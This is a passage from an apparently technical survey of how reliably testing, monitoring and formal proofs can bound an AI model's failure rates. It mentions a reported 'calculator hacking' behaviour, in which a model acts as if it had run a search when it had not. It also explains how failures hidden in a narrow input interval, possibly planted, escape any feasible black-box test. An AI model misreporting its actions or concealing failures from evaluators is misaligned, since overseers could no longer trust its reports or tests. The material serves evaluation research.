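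Srivastava's positive result concerns evaluators who can inspect the model's internals with a probe, a program that uses those internals to guess whether the dangerous condition holds. Srivastava proves that about 18·log(12/d)/(g²·r²) samples are enough to estimate the risk to within r with probability at least 1 − d, where g is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for a useless one. This evaluator also receives samples from real use, which the black-box evaluator never had, so the theorem does not show that inspection alone makes the difference.

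Those samples may account for the whole advantage. With a perfect probe and r = d = 0.05, the theorem requires about 39,000 samples each from real use and from testing. Someone who can grade responses from real use could average the grades of 738 responses, without a probe, and get the same guarantee from Hoeffding's inequality. The probe might still be useful if graders can't see the real responses, but the theorem doesn't compare inspection with black-box testing on the same data.

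Srivastava's correction for an imperfect probe also contains a mistake. Suppose the condition holds in 10% of real use, the model fails exactly when it holds, and the probe is right 90% of the time whether or not it holds. The true risk is 10%, but the formula gives 1.2%, even with unlimited samples from real use. It combines the average losses in the two groups that the probe creates, but doesn't account for how the mix of cases within each group depends on how common the condition is. The mistake doesn't affect the lower bounds for black-box testing.

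### Sampling from real use

The most direct remedy is to draw the test prompts from real use. A new model has no users before its release, so Williams and colleagues replayed people's conversations with the previous model. They picked random points in these conversations and had the new model write a response to replace the old one. An automatic grader then checked the new responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

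OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares predicted rates with the rates in actual use after each release. The median prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The rate predicted from the replays was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

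Williams and colleagues checked whether a change in users' conversations was the cause. They used GPT-5.4 to replay conversations from the GPT-5.2 period and from its own period, and the rates differed by a factor of at most about 2.5. The differences were much larger when they compared the replays of GPT-5.4's own conversations with what the model had originally done in them. They suspect the main cause was that the replays ran on different software from the public service. Importance weighting can't correct this kind of error, because the same prompt leads to different responses in the two settings.

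The replays were also not clearly better than assuming that rates would stay the same. For GPT-5.4, they were more accurate than the previous model's rates in 11 of 20 categories, and their average accuracy score was no better. They did better on larger changes, which matter more, and were more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI was testing its own method on its own models. It finalized its main GPT-5.4 predictions before looking at the outcomes, but it had updated the method after the model's release.

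Replayed traffic covers only part of real use. The main study left out business customers, software that calls the model directly, conversations with attachments, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It also replayed a single response at a time, so it couldn't show how users would react to the new model. A major new feature could attract prompts that no old conversation contains.

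Outside auditors rarely have access to such records. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Old public conversations can therefore replace private data when a rough estimate is enough.

Even when the test conversations match real use, a sample can miss rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect its replays to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to cause trouble and weighting the results to correct for this, but that can still miss failures in conversations nobody thought to oversample.

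### Monitoring after release and stating what a bound covers

After release, the developer can grade a random sample of actual responses from a given period. The binomial bounds apply directly to use in that period, without weights or assumptions about how users will behave. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that some unexpected failures appear only under the full range of real use, and looks for them in how users respond. But users encounter the failures first, so monitoring is better suited to failures the developer can correct in time than to a single irreversible disaster.

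A bound from last month may also be out of date. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more over one model's lifetime than from one model to the next, though changes to the model's instructions may partly explain this. Regular sampling can detect changes in the rate, but each new bound applies only to the period sampled.

Wu and colleagues recommend that evaluators state which assumptions about tasks a guarantee depends on. For example, a developer with no failures in 1,000 independently sampled replays could claim, with 95% confidence, that the model fails on at most 0.30% of single responses to ChatGPT conversations of the kind sampled in March, with the same tools and instructions. The same data support a bound of 1.5% for any use in which no kind of prompt is more than five times as common as it was in those conversations. A hospital that wants the model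 to answer patients' messages can then see that these bounds probably don't apply, because such messages may be a thousand times as common there as in ordinary ChatGPT use.

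## Correct behaviour on every input

Some claims cover every input, such as "this model adds any two numbers correctly" and "this model never reveals a patient's name". A single failure makes either claim false, however low the average failure rate.

In 1994 a number theorist noticed that his Intel Pentium processor sometimes divided incorrectly. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) recounts that Intel considered this "an extremely minor technical problem" but agreed to replace the faulty chips after weeks of bad publicity. Intel's view makes sense for a buyer who cares about the average error rate, but not for one who needs every division to be right.

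A language model that samples from its whole vocabulary gives every response a nonzero probability, so it is never strictly true that the model can't produce a particular response. If the software instead always picks the most probable token, each input has one response, which is either right or wrong.

One wrong response disproves the claim that a model behaves correctly on every input, but correct responses prove it only if the evaluator has tested every input. Wu and colleagues point out that, for any finite set of tests, another model could give the same answers on the tested inputs and arbitrary answers on the rest. Such a model could store the tested answers in a table.

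Random tests can bound a model's average failure rate, but they are unlikely to find a failure that occurs on only one input. There are 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, pairs of whole numbers below 2^20. If a model adds all but one of these pairs correctly, a billion random tests will miss the error 99.9% of the time.

### Failures hidden in an interval

Wu and colleagues prove that limiting a model's size doesn't rule out hidden failures, even though a real model can't store a trillion arbitrary answers. They consider functions that a small Boolean circuit (a network of logic gates such as AND and OR) can compute. Each function takes a string of n bits and returns 1 if the model fails on that input and 0 otherwise. The evaluator can choose T inputs in any way, including at random or in response to earlier results, and must estimate the number of failing inputs to within M.

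The theorem states that if

T · (2M + 1) ≤ 2^(n − 2),

no evaluator can succeed with probability at least 2/3 for every such function. It holds for all sufficiently large n and for circuit sizes of at least a constant times n.

The proof resembles the two-point argument. Each input represents a whole number from 0 to 2^n − 1. Model A never fails, and model B fails on W = 2M + 1 consecutive numbers, starting at a random number. A fair coin flip decides which model the evaluator gets.

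Consider first an evaluator who makes no random choices. Until a failure appears, this evaluator's queries are the same for both models. The interval has 2^n − W + 1 possible starting points, and a given query falls inside it for at most W of them. The chance that any of the T queries hits the interval is therefore at most TW/(2^n − W + 1), which is below 1/3 under the theorem's condition. (Wu and colleagues divide by 2^n instead, a small slip that doesn't affect the theorem.)

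With probability above 2/3, then, all the queries miss the interval, and the record contains no failures whichever model the coin flip selected. The evaluator therefore gives the same estimate in both cases. But the true counts are 0 and 2M + 1, so no estimate is within M of both. When all the queries miss, the estimate is wrong at least half the time, so the overall chance of error is above 1/3.

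An evaluator who makes random choices is picking at random among fixed plans, each with an average chance of error above 1/3. The evaluator's average chance of error is therefore also above 1/3, so for at least one function the evaluator errs with probability above 1/3.

The failures form an interval because a small circuit can recognise one by checking that the input is no lower than the interval's first number and no higher than its last. For 40-bit inputs, about 120 gates are enough. An arbitrary set of W inputs could require a far larger circuit.

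The table applies the argument to 40-bit inputs, such as pairs of numbers below 1,048,576.

| Allowed error in the count, M | Failures that can stay hidden | Share of all inputs | Queries that are not enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 in 1.1 trillion | 275 billion |
| 100 | 201 | 1 in 5.5 billion | 1.37 billion |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000,001 | 1 in 550,000 | 137,000 |

In the second row, the model fails on about 2 in 10 billion inputs, so a claim about the average failure rate would still hold. After 1.37 billion random queries with no failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 2.2 in a billion, which is correct for both models. That bound allows about 2,400 failing inputs, so the evaluator can certify that failures are very rare but can't tell whether there are 0 or 201 of them.

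A few thousand bits are enough to describe a circuit of 120 gates, but more than a billion answers can't identify it because nearly all the answers are the same. Each query without a failure rules out at most 201 of the 1.1 trillion possible intervals.

### When a few tests are enough

Wu and colleagues also give a case in which testing works. A parity function counts the ones in certain positions of the input and outputs 1 if the count is odd and 0 if it is even. Suppose the evaluator knows that the model computes some parity function and which positions it should use. If the model uses the wrong positions, it fails on exactly half of all inputs.

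Flipping a bit that only one of the two functions uses changes that function's answer but not the other's. So in each pair of inputs that differ only in that bit, the two functions agree on one input and disagree on the other.

Each random test therefore exposes a wrong function with probability ½, so k tests all miss it with probability 1/2^k. To keep this chance below δ, the evaluator needs about log₂(1/δ) tests, however long the input is. If a model passes five tests, the evaluator can be 97% confident that it is right on every input. With 20 tests, the chance of missing a wrong function is less than one in a million.

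Random testing works for parity functions because any two of them differ on half of all inputs. More generally, if every wrong function that the model might compute fails on at least a share g of inputs, passing about 3/g random tests gives 95% confidence that the model is correct on every input. For small circuits with n-bit inputs, g can be as low as 1/2^n, so this could take more tests than there are inputs. A set of functions forms an error-correcting code if any two of them differ on many inputs. *Short Locally Testable Codes and Proofs* gives the code made of parity functions as the simplest one that an evaluator can test with a few queries.

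The weak point is the assumption that the model computes some parity function. A model that matches the correct parity function on all but one input would almost always pass the test.

### Self-testing and self-correction

Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum (1994), in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*, replaced this assumption with a test. In the version for parity functions, the evaluator picks two random inputs x and y and adds them bit by bit without carrying, so that 1 + 1 = 0. The evaluator then checks whether

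f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y),

using the same kind of addition. Every parity function always passes. The evaluator doesn't need to know any right answers, because the test only compares the model's answers with each other.

If a function f passes the test with probability 1 − ε, some parity function agrees with it on all but at most a share ε of inputs. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell, 2012) gives a short proof. For each parity function, let c be the share of inputs on which it agrees with f minus the share on which it disagrees. The squares of these numbers add up to 1, so Σc³ can't exceed the largest c. The probability of passing is ½ + ½·Σc³, so the largest c is at least 1 − 2ε. The corresponding parity function therefore disagrees with f on at most a share ε of inputs. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) explains that the test works because a global violation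 of linearity implies many local violations.

If 300 rounds produce no violations, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the model agrees with some parity function on at least 99% of inputs. A few tests against known answers then show whether that function is the right one.

The remaining 1% could include an input that matters. To get a reliable answer for an input x, the user can pick a random y, ask the model for f(y) and f(x + y), and add the two answers. Both y and x + y are equally likely to be any input, so each answer is wrong with probability at most 1%. The sum is therefore right with probability at least 98% for every x. Taking the majority of nine such sums reduces the chance of error to less than one in two million.

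The same idea works for ordinary arithmetic. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) describes a corrector for multiplication. To multiply 57 by 68, the user might split the numbers into 20 + 37 and 45 + 23, ask the program for the four products of their parts (900, 460, 1,665 and 851), and add them to get 3,876. The full method wraps numbers around a fixed range so that each part is uniformly random. If the program is wrong on at most one in 16 random inputs, all four products are right at least three quarters of the time, so the user can repeat this with new splits and take the most common result. The matching self-test takes about 4,250 rounds for 95% confidence, however long the numbers are.

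*A Self-Tester for Linear Functions over the Integers* (Devadas and Rubinfeld, 2014) proves a similar result for multiplication by a fixed number and extends it to functions such as x + y. Its test needs about 1,300 rounds to have at least a 75% chance of rejecting a program that is wrong on an eighth of inputs.

*Reflections on the Pentium division bug* (Blum and Wasserman, 1996) suggests building such checkers and correctors into hardware and software to guard against errors like Intel's. The guarantee covers the program and its corrector together, since the program alone may still fail on some inputs. Self-correction requires an equation that links the answer for one input to the answers for random inputs. Arithmetic has many such equations, but there is no obvious one for a rule like "never reveal a patient's name".

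### Whether trained networks hide failures this way

Wu and colleagues expect, but don't prove, a similar impossibility result for neural networks, including transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Such a result is plausible because a transformer can simulate a Boolean circuit, using explicit weights given in *Transformers are Bayesian Networks* (2026), and the hidden interval needs only a very small circuit.

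But a person chose those weights, and training may never produce anything like them. The theorem requires the evaluator to be right about every small circuit, however unlikely training is to produce it. A trained network that sometimes adds incorrectly might fail on a recognisable kind of problem, such as sums with many carries, and an evaluator who tried such sums would find the failures quickly.

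The evaluator's conclusion therefore depends heavily on how likely they thought hidden failures were before testing. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has 201 failures in a random interval, and otherwise has none. After 1.37 billion well-spaced queries with no failure, that chance falls only to 43%. If it started at 1%, it falls to 0.75%. A low starting probability may be reasonable for an ordinary training process, but it is hard to defend if someone may have planted failures.

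### Proofs about the model itself

An evaluator who has the model's weights can sometimes prove a claim about a whole set of inputs without testing them one by one. For example, if x and y both lie between 0 and 1, then 2x − y must lie between −1 and 2. A verifier, a program that searches for such proofs, calculates limits like these for each layer of the network. If the limits on the final output exclude every wrong answer, the claim holds for every input in the set. If they are too loose, the verifier can divide the set into smaller parts and try again, but the number of parts can grow very quickly.

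*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest between such programs. In a typical task, the verifier must show that an image classifier gives the right answer for every image within a small distance of one given image. Such a proof covers far more images than anyone could test, but only those close to the original. Ladner and colleagues still describe neural network verification as an open problem. They also note that many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their results, so a proof about the idealised network may not hold for the running program in borderline cases.

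Proofs about transformers are still small in scale. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) used an understanding of how a model works internally to prove lower bounds on its accuracy. The models had only one layer and performed the toy task of finding the largest of several numbers. One major obstacle was that small unexplained errors compound, because a worst-case proof has to assume they all push the answer in the wrong direction.

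*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reached the scale of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. It verified a three-connection circuit for closing quotation marks over a declared set of 1,280 prompts. To make this possible, the researchers first removed the model's normalization steps and replaced some of its attention heads (components that move information between tokens) with short programs, so the proof applies to the modified model. An evaluator could also run all 1,280 prompts and check each response, so the main benefit at this scale is evidence about how the circuit works rather than wider coverage of inputs.

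A proof also requires an exact definition of correct behaviour. *Spec2Weights* (2026), which certifies small networks that language models write, warns that a network based on an outdated tax schedule would pass certification just as easily as one based on the current schedule. Correct addition is simple to define, but nobody has a definition of "never helps someone commit a crime" that a verifier could use.

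Developers can sometimes enforce a rule outside the model instead. If an airline's booking software rejects every refund above $500, for example, the developer only has to verify the code that enforces the limit.
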